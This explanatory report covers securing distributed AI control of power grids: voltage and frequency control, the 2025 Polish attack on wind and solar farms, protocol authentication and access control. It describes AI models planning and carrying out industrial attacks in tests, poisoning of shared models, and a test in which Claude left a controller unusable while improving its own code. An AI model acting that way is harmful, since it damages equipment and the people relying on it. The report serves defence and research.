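# Securing distributed AI control of electricity grids without collecting data centrally

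## What does it mean to let AI at the edge of the grid make control decisions?

An electricity grid carries power from generators to customers through a high-voltage transmission network and then a distribution network of substations and feeders (the lines that run out to streets and businesses). For most of the grid's history, control was central. A control room gathered measurements, large power stations adjusted their output, and customers used as much power as they liked. The distribution network now also has many solar panels, batteries and car chargers at its outer end, which engineers call the grid edge. Each small generator, battery or controllable load on the distribution network is called a distributed energy resource (DER).

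Most distributed energy resources come with a computer. An edge device is a computer at the grid edge that measures, decides or acts locally. Some edge devices now run models that learned from data how to respond, while older ones follow rules that an engineer wrote. Distributed AI control means letting those models choose or recommend the equipment's actions. Without central data collection, each device's telemetry, the stream of voltage, current and power measurements it records, must stay at the site.

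### Voltage, frequency and line loading

Grid control has to keep frequency, voltage and line loading within bounds. Frequency, the alternating current's cycles per second (60 Hz in North America, 50 Hz in Europe), drifts whenever generation and demand fall out of balance. Voltage rises near a busy solar plant and sags near a heavy load. Line loading is the current through a cable or transformer, which overheats if it carries too much. ESIG's *Grid Reliability During Normal Operations* (2025), a slide deck from an association of grid engineers, describes frequency as a property of a wide area and voltage as a local one. A device can therefore measure the whole system's frequency at its own terminals, but its own voltage reveals little about the voltage two streets away. Engineers usually state voltage per unit (pu), as a fraction of its nominal value, so 1.05 pu is 5% above nominal.

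Faults are the fastest events. When a line short-circuits, a protection relay has to detect the fault in less than one cycle, under a sixtieth of a second, and then open a circuit breaker, according to workshop slides from the University of North Dakota (2023). Frequency changes are the next fastest. If a large power station fails, the energy stored in the other spinning generators fills the gap for a few seconds, and the remaining plants have to respond in that time, according to NREL, a US government energy laboratory. In an example from the ESIG slides, a solar plant has a 5% droop setting, meaning that a 5% change in frequency would call for a 100% change in power. When frequency jumps by 1%, to 60.6 Hz, the plant cuts its output by 20% without any message from the control room. Setpoints, the values a device has to hold (such as 40 kW of output), change over minutes, and planning reserves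 and outages takes hours.

People cannot react quickly enough for the fast end of this range. According to the National Research Council's *Terrorism and the Electric Power Delivery System* (2012), instability can develop in seconds or tens of seconds. Operators needed a few minutes in a familiar emergency and 15 to 30 minutes in a new one. Grids have relied on automatic local control for decades for this reason, and AI changes only how the controller makes its decisions.

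Control room operators monitor and command equipment through a central system called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). A remote terminal unit (RTU) at a substation or plant sends measurements to this system and carries out its instructions. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) gives 5 and 60 seconds as example intervals for polling field devices. To manage DERs, several utilities are adding a distributed energy resource management system (DERMS), through which an operator or aggregator sends settings to many devices at once. At the edge of the grid, inverters turn direct current from solar panels or batteries into alternating current. They can also raise or lower the local voltage by injecting or absorbing reactive power, which does no useful work on average.

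### One instruction, from the control room to an inverter

In a simplified example, five sites, A to E, connect to a feeder at the same point, where the voltage has to stay between 0.95 and 1.05 pu. Each site has a 100 kW solar inverter and a local controller. The voltage is 1.02 pu with no sun and rises by 0.01 pu for every 100 kW of solar output, though real feeders behave less simply. On a bright afternoon, all five inverters run at full power, producing 500 kW together, and the voltage reaches 1.07 pu.

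SCADA brings that reading to the control room. The operator asks the DERMS to hold the group to 300 kW, which would bring the voltage back to 1.05 pu. The operator doesn't need to know how each inverter takes its settings, because a DERMS turns a request for a service into detailed settings for each device, according to EPRI, a research institute for the power industry. Here the DERMS sends out five setpoints of 60 kW. At site C, the message reaches a DER gateway, which EPRI describes as an on-site platform that connects the equipment to the utility's control systems and holds some logic of its own. The local controller passes the 60 kW setpoint to the inverter, the inverter ramps down at its configured rate, and the next poll shows 1.05 pu.

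The equipment has little room to depart from the instructions it receives. According to NREL's summary, IEEE 1547-2018, the US standard for connecting DERs, requires a DER to be able to limit its power and to respond within two seconds to an instruction that disables its service. Every step in the chain as described would work the same way with a setpoint of 0 kW or 100 kW, whether or not that value was sensible.

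Inverters also act without instructions. As a backstop, ESIG recommends a rule that starts to cut an inverter's output when voltage rises above 1.06 pu. At 1.07 pu the rule would reduce output at all five sites, but it stops doing so once voltage falls to 1.06 pu, so it cannot bring the voltage back within the limit by itself.

### Where the data sits and where the decision falls

The oldest arrangement sends all data to a central controller, which makes the decisions. Ortmann, Bolognani and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *Fully Distributed Peer-to-Peer Optimal Voltage Control with Minimal Model Requirements* that such a controller, given voltage readings from every inverter, will reach acceptable voltages whenever that is possible. However, this requires a communication channel to every inverter and a central model of the whole grid.

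It is also possible to train with central knowledge and then decide locally. Shahbaz, Hammad and Farraj (2025), in *An Interpretable Federated Learning Control Framework Design for Smart Grid Resilience*, simulated this on a standard ten-generator model of the New England transmission system. A central controller with system-wide measurements computed the response to a disturbance. A small neural network at each generator learned to approximate the part of that response that depends on the rest of the system, using only the generator's own frequency and phase angle. (The networks also pooled what they learned through federated learning, in which participants exchange model updates and keep their raw data.)

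The team trained the controllers on one short circuit and tested them on four others. After one of these faults, with half of the generators on learned controllers and the rest still under the central one, the learned group settled in 57 seconds on average, compared with 140 seconds for a fixed local rule. With 80% of the generators on learned controllers, it took 500 seconds, compared with 100 for the fixed rule. After another fault, the fixed rule was faster at every share above 10%. The learned controllers therefore worked best while the central controller they imitate was still running much of the system, which is a drawback for a fallback.

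Or both data and decisions can stay at the site. Liu, Giraldo and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Reinforcement Learning Using Local Smart Meter Data for Voltage Regulation*, had batteries on a simulated low-voltage network learn by trial and error from their own smart meters. Such a learner needs to know what its action would do to the voltage, and normally a model of the whole network supplies the answer. Liu and colleagues used Thévenin's theorem instead: from one meter's position, the rest of the grid behaves like a single voltage source E behind a single impedance Z. Two successive readings of voltage V and current I are enough to work out both:

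Z = (V₁ − V₂) / (I₂ − I₁), and E = V₁ + Z·I₁

If the current barely changes between readings, the divisor is close to zero and the result is meaningless. Some raw voltage estimates were wrong by 2,500%. A fitted correction reduced the error to about ±4%, and a neural network reduced it to about ±2%. That was accurate enough for training, which took about a third as long as with the central model. The remaining error is still large relative to a voltage band that extends only 5% either side of nominal. The simulated batteries, at 60 kW and 3 MWh, were also far bigger than any household's.

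Controllers that learn alone can also overcorrect. At sites A to E, each controller measures 1.07 pu and can change only its own output. Lowering the voltage to 1.05 pu would take a cut of 200 kW, but each site has only 100 kW, so it shuts off entirely. When all five do this, the voltage falls to 1.02 pu and 300 kW of solar power that the grid could have accepted is wasted. Liu and colleagues describe the same behaviour in batteries that trained separately, which charge or discharge too hard because each one learned to correct the voltage without help from its neighbours. In their remedy, neighbouring controllers exchange planned actions and estimated voltages, then change the plans only as much as needed to stay within the limits, so even the most local design needs some communication.

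### Advice and action

Some models at the edge forecast solar output or demand, and some look for faults or for signs of an intruder in the network traffic. Others set an inverter's reactive power or decide when a battery charges. The US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with seven partner agencies. It describes small pre-trained models in modern controllers at the RTU level, where they detect anomalies, balance load and maintain a known safe state. NREL has worked on optimisation software that would run inside smart meters and coordinate the DERs around them. Most of these programs are small. The neural network that Shahbaz and colleagues used, for example, had 768 adjustable parameters. The agencies say that large language models, by contrast, almost certainly should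 not make safety decisions in industrial systems.

Whether a model advises or acts makes a large difference to security. A person can reject a forecast or an intrusion alarm, but a voltage controller or a battery dispatcher changes the physical grid before anyone looks. CISA and ASD's ACSC want operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and to keep the ability to return to conventional automation or manual control. Human review is workable for setpoints that change over minutes. A controller that acts every few seconds cannot wait for an operator who needs minutes, so its decisions have to be checked automatically.

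The boundary is also less firm than it sounds. If a battery dispatcher uses a model's forecast without anyone reading it first, the forecast is part of the control loop, whatever its label. The same goes for a fault detector connected directly to a breaker.

### Why keep telemetry local, and what it costs

The usual argument for making control decisions at the edge is that it avoids delay, and this argument is strong for anything fast. NIST notes that some systems need computation as close as possible to the sensors. In a study of frequency, described in ACHR News' *Protecting Power System Frequency With Distributed Energy Resources*, NREL staff found that longer delays between device and control centre generally raised the chance of instability. The argument is weaker for voltage, because the controller that Ortmann and colleagues tested adjusted its inverters every ten seconds, which leaves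 time for a message to reach a control room and come back.

Bandwidth matters more when devices take frequent readings. Shahbaz and colleagues sampled their simulated generators a thousand times a second. At that rate, a device in the field would record 5,000 readings between polls from a SCADA system that polls every five seconds.

At sites like A to E, the better reasons for keeping data local concern who owns it and who might steal it. Five sites may have five owners. In an IEEE task force report, *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems*, Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues (2026) point out that coordinating DERs on a large scale multiplies the parties involved and the trust boundaries between them. Power readings can also reveal activity, such as when a household is at home or when a factory runs a shift. A central archive is also worth stealing.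 CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that attackers could use pooled operational data to aim for more precise physical damage. Local storage removes that archive but does not settle the privacy question, because a trained model may retain traces of the measurements it was trained on.

The drawback is that no device has information about the whole grid. Ortmann and colleagues demonstrated this on a real 400 V feeder at the Technical University of Denmark, with two solar inverters and a battery. The battery fed 10 kW into the feeder through a thin cable, which raised its own voltage above 1.05 pu. Under the standard local rule, each inverter adjusted its reactive power according to its own voltage alone. The battery's inverter reached its limit without correcting the overvoltage. The solar inverters measured no overvoltage, so they did not help lower the battery's voltage. For a while, one of them injected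 reactive power, which made the battery's overvoltage worse.

The team then let neighbouring inverters exchange messages, with no central computer. Once the battery's inverter reached its limit, a number in its messages began to grow, and the nearest solar inverter responded by absorbing reactive power. When that inverter reached its limit, the next one began absorbing reactive power too. All voltages came back within bounds.

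A test on a single feeder is enough to prove that purely local rules can fail, but it is weaker evidence that messages between neighbours will be enough on a large network. In the team's simulations, three nodes needed 35 rounds of messages to solve the coordination problem and a hundred nodes needed nearly 20,000, although stopping early often made the result only slightly worse. In the feeder test, when no setting of the inverters could fix the voltage, they stayed at their limits for several minutes after the cause had gone, because no single controller could detect that the task was impossible.

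More communication between controllers narrows the gap with a central optimiser but does not close it. In simulations reported in *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (2025), learned voltage controllers performed better the more they could communicate. Even when every controller was linked to every other, they lacked the data that a central optimiser would have from points on the feeder without controllers.

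### Instructions, measurements, learning and software

Saman Zonouz, who runs a security laboratory for power systems and similar equipment, calls AI "both a shield and a target for the grid" in Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026). He wants the grid to keep operating safely when an AI system fails or an attacker gets into it. For A to E, that means securing four things.

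Instructions need securing first, because a setpoint that reaches site C should come from someone authorised to send it and should be safe to carry out. False measurements can do as much harm. If the controllers read 0.94 pu when the true voltage is 1.05, they will release the solar output they were holding back, and the voltage will climb to 1.07. An attacker who can rewrite the controller at site C needs neither a forged setpoint nor a false reading. NIST includes unauthorised changes to instructions, inaccurate information and modified software among the incidents that industrial systems may face. AI adds risks that come from learning. Zografopoulos and colleagues name the theft of trained models and poisoning, which means corrupting a model by tampering with its training data or with the updates sent during training. If the five sites train one model together, a corrupted update from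 site C can end up in the controllers of the other four.

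## Who could attack these devices, and what have attackers already done?

On 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms, attackers disabled control equipment at at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. The same day, they tried to erase the computers of a manufacturing company and of a combined heat and power plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million customers. Dragos, an industrial security firm that helped with the response, describes this in *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* as the first major coordinated attack on DERs at scale. CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency response team, published the most detailed account, *Energy Sector Incident Report*, a month later.

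### Default passwords and an unused signature check

Each farm feeds the distribution network through an unstaffed substation, which the grid operator monitors and controls through an RTU. At every affected site, one box served as both the firewall and the VPN that engineers use to log in remotely. Anyone on the internet could reach its login, which required a username and password but no second factor, such as a code from a phone. The attackers reset these boxes to factory settings, which erased most of the logs, so CERT Polska could not establish exactly how they got in. Some of the boxes had known security holes that went unfixed for long periods. Companies in the industry also tend to reuse accounts and passwords across sites, so one stolen password may have given the attackers access to several farms.

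Once inside, the attackers relied mostly on default passwords. Most of the farms had Hitachi RTUs with the factory login still active, and that login allowed users to replace the firmware, the built-in software that runs the device. The attackers uploaded a corrupted copy, which made the RTUs restart endlessly. On another maker's RTUs, they logged in with the default password and deleted the files. In two cases they disabled protection relays through a default account that would have switched itself off if the installer had followed the manufacturer's recommendations. Some on-site operator computers had a different password from the usual one. The attackers tried and failed to break it, and left those computers undamaged. The report has no controlled comparison, but this difference suggests that changing the usual password, which costs very little, helps protect devices.

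A digital signature on firmware lets a device confirm that the file came from the manufacturer and that nobody has changed it. Hitachi introduced a signature check in version 13.2.1, but owners had to turn it on. Of the four firmware versions at the farms, only 13.5.2.0 was recent enough to include the check, and nobody had turned it on. Doing so might not have helped, because the check had a flaw that let attackers bypass it until Hitachi fixed it in version 13.7.7. The corrupted firmware was labelled 13.5.3.0, a version that none of the farms used, so the attackers had probably obtained it elsewhere and prepared it in advance.

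### Why the power stayed on

Without working RTUs, the grid operators could no longer monitor or control the farms remotely, but the farms kept generating. CERT Polska warns that the attackers had enough access to put generation at risk too. According to The Record's *Cyberattack on Poland's power grid hit around 30 facilities, new report says*, Dragos could not tell whether the attackers had tried to send operating commands or had only wanted to cut communications. Attackers need detailed knowledge of how each system is set up to take control of such equipment, but not to break it.

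CERT Polska also concluded that losing all 30 sites would not have affected the stability of the Polish grid at that time. It cites analyses of their combined capacity without giving the calculation, but the conclusion is plausible given the sizes involved. ThaiCERT's *Coordinated Cyberattacks Hit Polish Power Plants, Impacting Over 30 Sites* puts the affected capacity at about 1.2 GW, roughly 5% of Polish output. Poland's grid is synchronised with most of continental Europe's, so its neighbours' reserves would have helped to cover the loss. *Destabilizing Power Grid and Energy Market by Cyberattacks on Smart Inverters* (Hui, Karumba and colleagues, 2025) cites 4.5 GW as the fast reserve of the European operators' network, nearly four times the capacity at risk. CERT Polska's conclusion applies only to those 30 sites in that period. ThaiCERT's more pessimistic summary of the Dragos findings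 rules out a nationwide blackout but describes a high potential for severe frequency instability.

Governments have described the danger in stronger terms. A Polish minister said the attack came "very close" to causing a blackout, and the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* states that 500,000 people could have lost electricity. CERT Polska's findings on the wind and solar farms don't support that number. It may have come from the large plant, which supplies heat to a similar number of customers. Security software there stopped the file-erasing program after it had started on more than 100 machines.

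### The dispute over who did it

CERT Polska found that the servers and hijacked routers the attackers used largely matched the infrastructure of a group that security companies call Static Tundra or Berserk Bear. That group had a record of spying on energy companies but was not publicly known to have destroyed anything. ESET, a security company whose software blocked the wiper (the file-erasing program) at a Polish energy company, attributed the wiper with medium confidence to Sandworm, a group linked to Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU. ESET cited the wiper's resemblance to an earlier one from Ukraine, the way the attackers distributed it, and Sandworm's history of attacking energy companies. Dragos reached a similar view with moderate confidence.

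On 13 July 2026, the UK and EU member states formally blamed Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's security service, for the attack on Poland's grid. Holyrood reports that the UK treats Static Tundra and Berserk Bear as other names for Centre 16, so the governments sided with CERT Polska on who was responsible. The Kremlin has repeatedly denied carrying out offensive cyber operations, according to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*.

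The technical accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. ESET attributes only the wiper to Sandworm and accepts that another group may have done the preparatory work. CERT Polska also saw similarities to Sandworm's tools, but found them too general to establish who was responsible. In both accounts, a state agency able to prepare for weeks got into the RTUs using factory passwords.

### A route through the grid operator's own network

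In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* revealed that attackers had also entered a smaller heat and power plant serving 50,000 residents. Staff had blamed the plant's shutdown on a contractor, because maintenance was under way, and had reported it for information only.

The attackers started from a compromised wind farm, whose substation had a cellular router for communicating with the grid operator over a private mobile network. The operator managed this network, and the industry generally trusts such networks, but any connected device could contact any other. From the router, the attackers found a controller at the heat plant that still had its default password and used it to enter the plant's control network. They explored that network for about a week. On 29 December they stopped the controllers of a steam turbine and a water treatment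 system and locked the staff out with new passwords. The staff reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups while the attackers were still connected, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

The grid operator had tried to prevent a different attack, in which someone gets from a hacked substation into the control room. It required its link to each RTU to run over a serial connection, which makes that harder, and the wind farm complied. But no rule covered the router's administration page, and nothing blocked network connections between sites.

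CERT Polska recommends blocking traffic between devices on a private mobile network. This is a problem for distributed control, because neighbouring controllers like those Ortmann and colleagues tested need to exchange messages. Where devices must communicate, CERT Polska advises owners to assess the risk on the assumption that an attacker may already control one of them. If sites A to E share such a network, site C should treat a message from site B much as it would treat one from the internet.

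### AI tools for attackers

If a lack of detailed knowledge held the Polish attackers back, tools that supply it would make the next attack more dangerous. In August 2026 the US National Security Agency and four other federal agencies issued a warning, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), about a threat to programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the small industrial computers that run machinery in factories, waterworks and power plants. Attackers were using AI to write scripts against Siemens PLCs in the United States and disguising the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. The agencies believe the attackers were studying their targets, testing techniques and preparing for later disruption.

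The scripts depended on known flaws, outdated software, default passwords and controllers that anyone on the internet could reach, and the advisory describes no new vulnerability. According to the agencies, AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to build working tools, but they give no measurements. Some attackers use no exploit. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes a group that has used the vendors' own configuration software to connect to exposed controllers since at least March 2026. US agencies believe the group is affiliated with Iran.

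There is also some evidence that AI is helping attackers with the harder task of understanding an unfamiliar plant. Process Online's *Adversaries leveraging public AI tools to target OT systems* reports an investigation of an intruder who had no prior interest in industrial equipment. Commercial AI tools helped the intruder recognise an industrial control system and work out a route to it. The results are uneven, however. CERT Polska believes that a language model wrote part of the wiper used on the manufacturing company in the Polish attacks. The code overwrote about two-thirds of each file, apparently to save time, but this was slower than overwriting the whole file.

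In October 2026, Frenos published tests of how well ten AI models could plan attacks on industrial systems. The models received information about a target and had to put together the steps towards a specified objective. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, gives the success rates for complete plans, from 2,520 attempts:

| Models | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The three best | Roughly 90% |
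| Three others that Frenos also considered frontier models | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model (free to download and run) | 36.2% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

Frenos sells security, so it benefits from alarm, and it did not name the models. The tests measured only planning. However, the researchers used a simple setup and think a better one would have raised the scores.

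In other tests, AI models carried out attacks rather than only planning them. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that models met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment in an isolated laboratory run by the consulting firm Booz Allen. Starting from a compromised device at the edge of the network, they reached the control network in just over 16 minutes. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested seven models released up to February 2026 on two simulated attacks, one of them a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that the models got further when they used more computing power, with no sign of the gains levelling off.

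An attacker with such tools could study thirty differently configured sites in the time one used to take. Small sites have been protected because studying them took too much effort, and that protection is weakening.

### Why many small devices matter together

A single solar inverter is too small to disturb a national grid and can do only limited harm on its own feeder. Suppose sites A to E each hold their output to 60 kW, which puts the voltage at its limit of 1.05 pu. If an attacker instructs site C alone to produce 100 kW, the voltage rises to 1.054 pu, but if all five sites receive that instruction, it rises to 1.07 pu. Because the whole grid shares one frequency, an attacker who controls enough inverters in different places can disturb the entire grid.

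Hui and colleagues examined this with a year of electricity market data from one Australian state. They treated the grid as one large spinning machine, in which the frequency f changes at a rate of

df/dt = (f₀ / 2) × (ΔP / K)

where f₀ is the normal frequency of 50 Hz, ΔP is the gap between generation and demand in megawatts, and K is the energy stored in spinning machines in megawatt-seconds. With an illustrative K of 10,000 and a sudden loss of 300 MW, frequency would start to fall by 0.75 Hz per second. The grid automatically disconnects a first block of customers at 48.75 Hz, and frequency would reach that level in under two seconds if nothing else responded. Reserve generators do respond, but none of them reaches full power instantly.

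In March 2021, clouds moving over Western Australia cut rooftop solar output by about 300 MW within a few minutes. Frequency dropped to 49.5 Hz, but customers kept their power. An attacker could switch off the same amount all at once and choose a time when reserves were low.

Grid operators size their reserves for accidents such as the failure of a large power station, and these reserves can be small compared with rooftop solar output. At times in the study, the reserves available to raise the frequency equalled only 10% to 15% of rooftop solar output, and those available to lower it equalled 5% to 10%. The largest inverter brand had 23% of the Australian market in 2022. If its share of output in the state studied was similar, an attacker who compromised that manufacturer's update or cloud service could have changed output by more than the reserves could cover at those times.

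Hui and colleagues still conclude that an attack would need careful planning to have a serious impact. They also assume that the attacker can already command many inverters. Earlier research on car chargers in New York City found that the city then had too few for an attack to work.

Attackers could also harm a grid by increasing demand, because added load has the same effect in the equation as lost generation. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts warn hackers could shut down entire power grids*, reports a warning that attackers could do this by hijacking cloud accounts, because AI training can cause spikes in electricity use. They would enter through a customer's account at a data centre, which no grid operator controls.

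Outside the electricity industry, an attacker has already targeted hundreds of small controllers at once. According to IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026), the attacker changed the defrost settings on refrigeration controllers at more than 700 shops in France on 11 and 12 October 2026. The new settings alone caused fires, damaged equipment and spoiled food worth tens of millions of euros. France blamed a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

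### What each attacker can reach

The Polish attackers began as outsiders, then used accounts that the equipment accepted as genuine, so login checks could no longer distinguish them from engineers. An insider starts with that access and usually also knows the site's limits and alarms.

SANS, a security training organisation, warns that compromising one engineering firm or vendor can give an attacker leverage over dozens of operators. Signed firmware offers little protection if the attacker obtains the supplier's signing key, because the malicious update then carries a valid signature.

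Learning and automation add two more attackers. One is a site that poisons a model it helps to train, and the other is a compromised AI agent, a program that uses a model to choose and carry out actions. An agent can do whatever its accounts permit, and an attacker who feeds it false information may be able to steer it. An agent can also do damage by mistake. Cybersecurity Dive reports a test in which researchers had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, adapt an attack to a different controller. Claude succeeded with their help, then left the controller unusable while trying to improve its own code.

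| Attacker | What they can reach | Which defence answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Logins open to the internet, devices with default passwords, and other sites on a shared network | A second login factor, a unique password for each device, and blocked traffic between sites |
| Holder of a stolen credential | Every device the account may command, through messages that look genuine | Narrow permissions for each account, and local refusal, in which the device itself declines an unsafe instruction |
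| Insider | The same devices, often with the right to change their limits and alarms | A second person's approval for changes, and safety limits that no remote account can alter |
| Supplier | Firmware and cloud commands for a whole brand of devices | Updates in small batches, a mix of brands, and attestation, a hardware-backed report of the software a device is running |
| Compromised participant in training | The shared model, and through it the controllers at other sites | Ways of combining updates that limit each site's influence, and tests before a site adopts a new model |
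| Compromised AI agent | Every tool and account that its owner has connected to it | Few permissions, human approval for slow decisions, and fixed limits on the device for fast ones |

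## How can a device recognise an unauthorised instruction?

When a 60 kW setpoint arrives at site C, the gateway can check whether the message is genuine, whether the sender may command this inverter, whether that sender usually writes such values, and whether the value suits present conditions. The gateway needs only a cryptographic key to confirm that the message is genuine, but it needs live readings from the feeder and weeks of past instructions to judge the value against present conditions. Only this last check can catch an attacker who steals the DERMS operator's credentials and then sends ordinary values.

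### Is the message genuine?

Older grid protocols were designed without a way to check who sent an instruction. Modbus dates from 1979 and is still common in inverters. It could not confirm a sender's identity until October 2018, according to *Recommendations for Trust and Encryption in DER Interoperability Standards* (Obert, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2019). DNP3 also started without security features. The DNP Users Group's *Innovative Technology for Reliable and Secure OT Communications* describes it as the most widely used protocol for electricity transmission and distribution in North America. A device that uses either protocol in its original form will carry out any well-formed instruction that reaches it.

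DNP3 Secure Authentication, an option since 2012, adds a challenge to each important instruction. Cremers, Dehnel-Wild and Milner (2017), in *Secure Authentication in the Grid*, set out how version 5 works:

1. The control room sends an instruction, such as a setpoint of 60 kW, to an RTU.
2. The RTU holds the instruction, raises a counter by one, and replies with the counter and a new random number.
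3. The control room feeds the instruction, the RTU's reply and a secret key into a function that produces a short code, and sends the code back.
4. The RTU, which has the same key, does the same calculation. It carries out the instruction only if the two codes match.

Someone without the key cannot produce the code, and changing 60 kW to 100 kW in transit would make the codes differ. Replaying an old recording also fails, because the random number has changed. After the first exchange, the control room can skip the challenge and send each instruction with a code it calculates from the last challenge and the next counter value.

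Unless the owner chooses other limits, the secret key expires after about 15 minutes or 1,000 important messages, so an attacker who steals it can use it only briefly. A longer-lived key encrypts its replacement. According to the standard, storing the longer-lived key carelessly compromises the whole scheme.

Cremers and colleagues used Tamarin, a program that proves properties of security protocols, to analyse all the parts of the scheme together. They proved that even an attacker who controls the network cannot forge, alter or replay an instruction. An attack that earlier researchers had reported does not work against the standard as written. The proof assumes unbreakable cryptography and correct software, and the scheme protects only owners who turn it on. Nobody at the Polish farms had turned on Hitachi's signature check, and DNP3 authentication could go unused in the same way. *Secure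 Authentication*, a page from a Rockwell Automation controller manual, lists it as a setting that can be turned on or off.

Protocols common in Europe have the same gap. NettedAutomation (2025), a consultancy, quotes guidance that two International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standards, IEC 60870-5-104 and IEC 61850, provide no secure authentication by themselves. The guidance recommends the extensions in IEC 62351, a family of security standards, but warns that they may affect performance and that someone has to manage the keys. Some substation messages, such as an order to trip a breaker, are too urgent for a challenge and a reply. For these, IEC (2020) specifies codes inside the message and a procedure for recognising replayed messages.

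California's default protocol for DERs, IEEE 2030.5, uses certificates instead of a shared secret key. A certificate is a digitally signed statement of a device's identity, and its signatures lead back to one authority that every device trusts. Before any instruction passes, the utility's server and the gateway at site C verify each other's certificates, then agree on a new key that encrypts and authenticates the rest of the exchange. The server also calculates a 160-bit fingerprint from site C's certificate and ends the connection if that fingerprint is not on its list of enrolled devices.

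Obert and colleagues found several weaknesses in the version that California adopted in 2018. Certificates never expired and the rules prohibited the usual ways of revoking them, so a stolen device key would stay valid indefinitely. The protocol also had no way to replace its cryptographic algorithms, which would matter if quantum computers broke the current signatures. Many inverters lacked the memory for encryption, so a gateway had to translate each message into unprotected Modbus. Anyone who can reach the cable between the gateway and its inverter can bypass the certificates, so the two should be as close together as possible.

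A valid code or certificate proves only that the sender has the key. If an attacker takes over the DERMS, it will authenticate the attacker's setpoints exactly as it does the operator's.

### May this sender command this device?

Johnson (2021), in *Recommendations for Distributed Energy Resource Access Control*, distinguishes authentication (establishing who a user is) from authorisation (establishing what that user may do). The United States had about 2.5 million DER installations at the time, and owners, manufacturers, aggregators and utilities all needed some access to them. An owner may need only to read the output of one inverter, while a grid operator needs to change the settings of thousands.

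Narrow permissions are especially important on a grid because one stolen identity can reach many devices. In an office, many people use a few servers, but EPRI points out that on a grid a few control computers command many field devices, mostly with no person involved.

DNP3 is behind on authorisation. Cremers and colleagues found no explicit concept of it in the standard. Version 5 does let a control room use a different key for each of its users, partly so that an RTU can give them different rights. blytkerchan (2019), in the blog post *Authentication of individual users in DNP3 Secure Authentication*, argues that this cannot really work because the control room's computer uses all of the keys, so an attacker who takes over that computer can pose as any user. The DNP Users Group is developing a separate protocol for managing permissions, but the wider revision of DNP3 may take a while,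 as IEEE's *22 Oct 2025 NesCom recommendations v1* (2025) supports an extension to the end of 2027. Meanwhile DNP3 is spreading further to the grid edge. IEEE published a DNP3 profile for DERs in February 2026, according to PAC World's *IEC TC57 Industry Updates*.

IEC's *Power systems management and associated information exchange* (2026), a standard for roles in power systems, describes a more complete scheme. Each person or program receives an access token, a small file that states the holder's role and area of responsibility and when the token expires. A DERMS token might permit changes to power limits on one feeder until 6 p.m. Site C's gateway would check that a trusted issuer created the token, that it has not expired, and that it covers this feeder and this kind of instruction.

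The gateway can verify some types of token without contacting a central server, so it can keep checking them when communications fail. But a gateway that is cut off cannot check whether the issuer has revoked a token, which is a good reason to keep tokens short-lived. The standard relies on other documents to define what each role may do, and the one for DNP3 is not yet available.

Rules about roles and zones stop an installer's account from changing voltage settings and an RTU in one part of the network from commanding equipment in another. In Poland, the lack of such a boundary helped attackers move from a wind farm's network to a heat plant. But the rules allow everything a stolen account has permission to do, and a DERMS account may have permission to change every DER on the feeder.

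Monitoring how an account behaves can narrow this gap. Chandrasekaran, Popoola and colleagues (2026), in *ZT-DAC*, put such a check on an edge gateway in a laboratory at Iowa State University. The gateway first confirms the sender's role, the requested action, the certificate and the health of the sender's device. It also calculates a trust score:

T = 100 × (1 − 0.3a − 0.3b − 0.2c − 0.2d)

Each letter stands for a risk between 0 and 1: *a* for how often the account is sending requests, *b* for how many of them the gateway recently refused, *c* for the time of day and *d* for the reputation of the network address. The gateway refuses any request that scores below 85. A trained model then estimates a second trust score, which must also reach 85.

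Logging in at an unusual hour can be enough for a refusal. If c is 1 and the other risks are zero, the score is 80, so an engineer who logs in at three in the morning to deal with a storm could be refused.

The team tested the gateway on 5,248 artificial requests. The rules and formula blocked every illegitimate request but also refused 14.4% of the legitimate ones. The model refused only 3.9% of legitimate requests but accepted 10.7% of illegitimate ones. Because a request must pass both stages, the model's lower refusal rate does not reduce the number of legitimate requests that the rules refuse. Both stages were fast enough, taking about 6 and 3 milliseconds on average.

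The model's figures probably overstate its performance. The reported counts add up to all 5,248 requests, which would include the 70% that the model trained on, and the trust scores it learned to predict came from the team's own formula. A more basic limitation is that neither stage uses the number in the instruction, so a request to change site C's power limit gets the same trust score whether the new limit is 0 kW or 100 kW.

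### Has this sender written such a value before?

In *Checking DER Commands Against Grid Context Catches Credentialed Attacks Static Checks Miss*, Blakely (2026) of Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre, tested two checks that do consider the number. A lookup compares an instruction with what is familiar for that sender and device, and a context check compares it with what operators did under similar conditions.

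The lookup learns from a month of normal instructions. It refuses an instruction if the sender does not commonly command that device, though it makes some allowance for sender-device pairs that resemble familiar ones. It also refuses a value outside the device's past range, plus a margin. If the DERMS account tries to open a breaker that it has never operated, the lookup will probably refuse the instruction.

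An attacker can get past the lookup by sending a familiar value from the expected account. If the operator has often limited site C to 60 kW on spring afternoons, the lookup will accept a 60 kW limit at any hour and in any season.

### Does the value suit present conditions?

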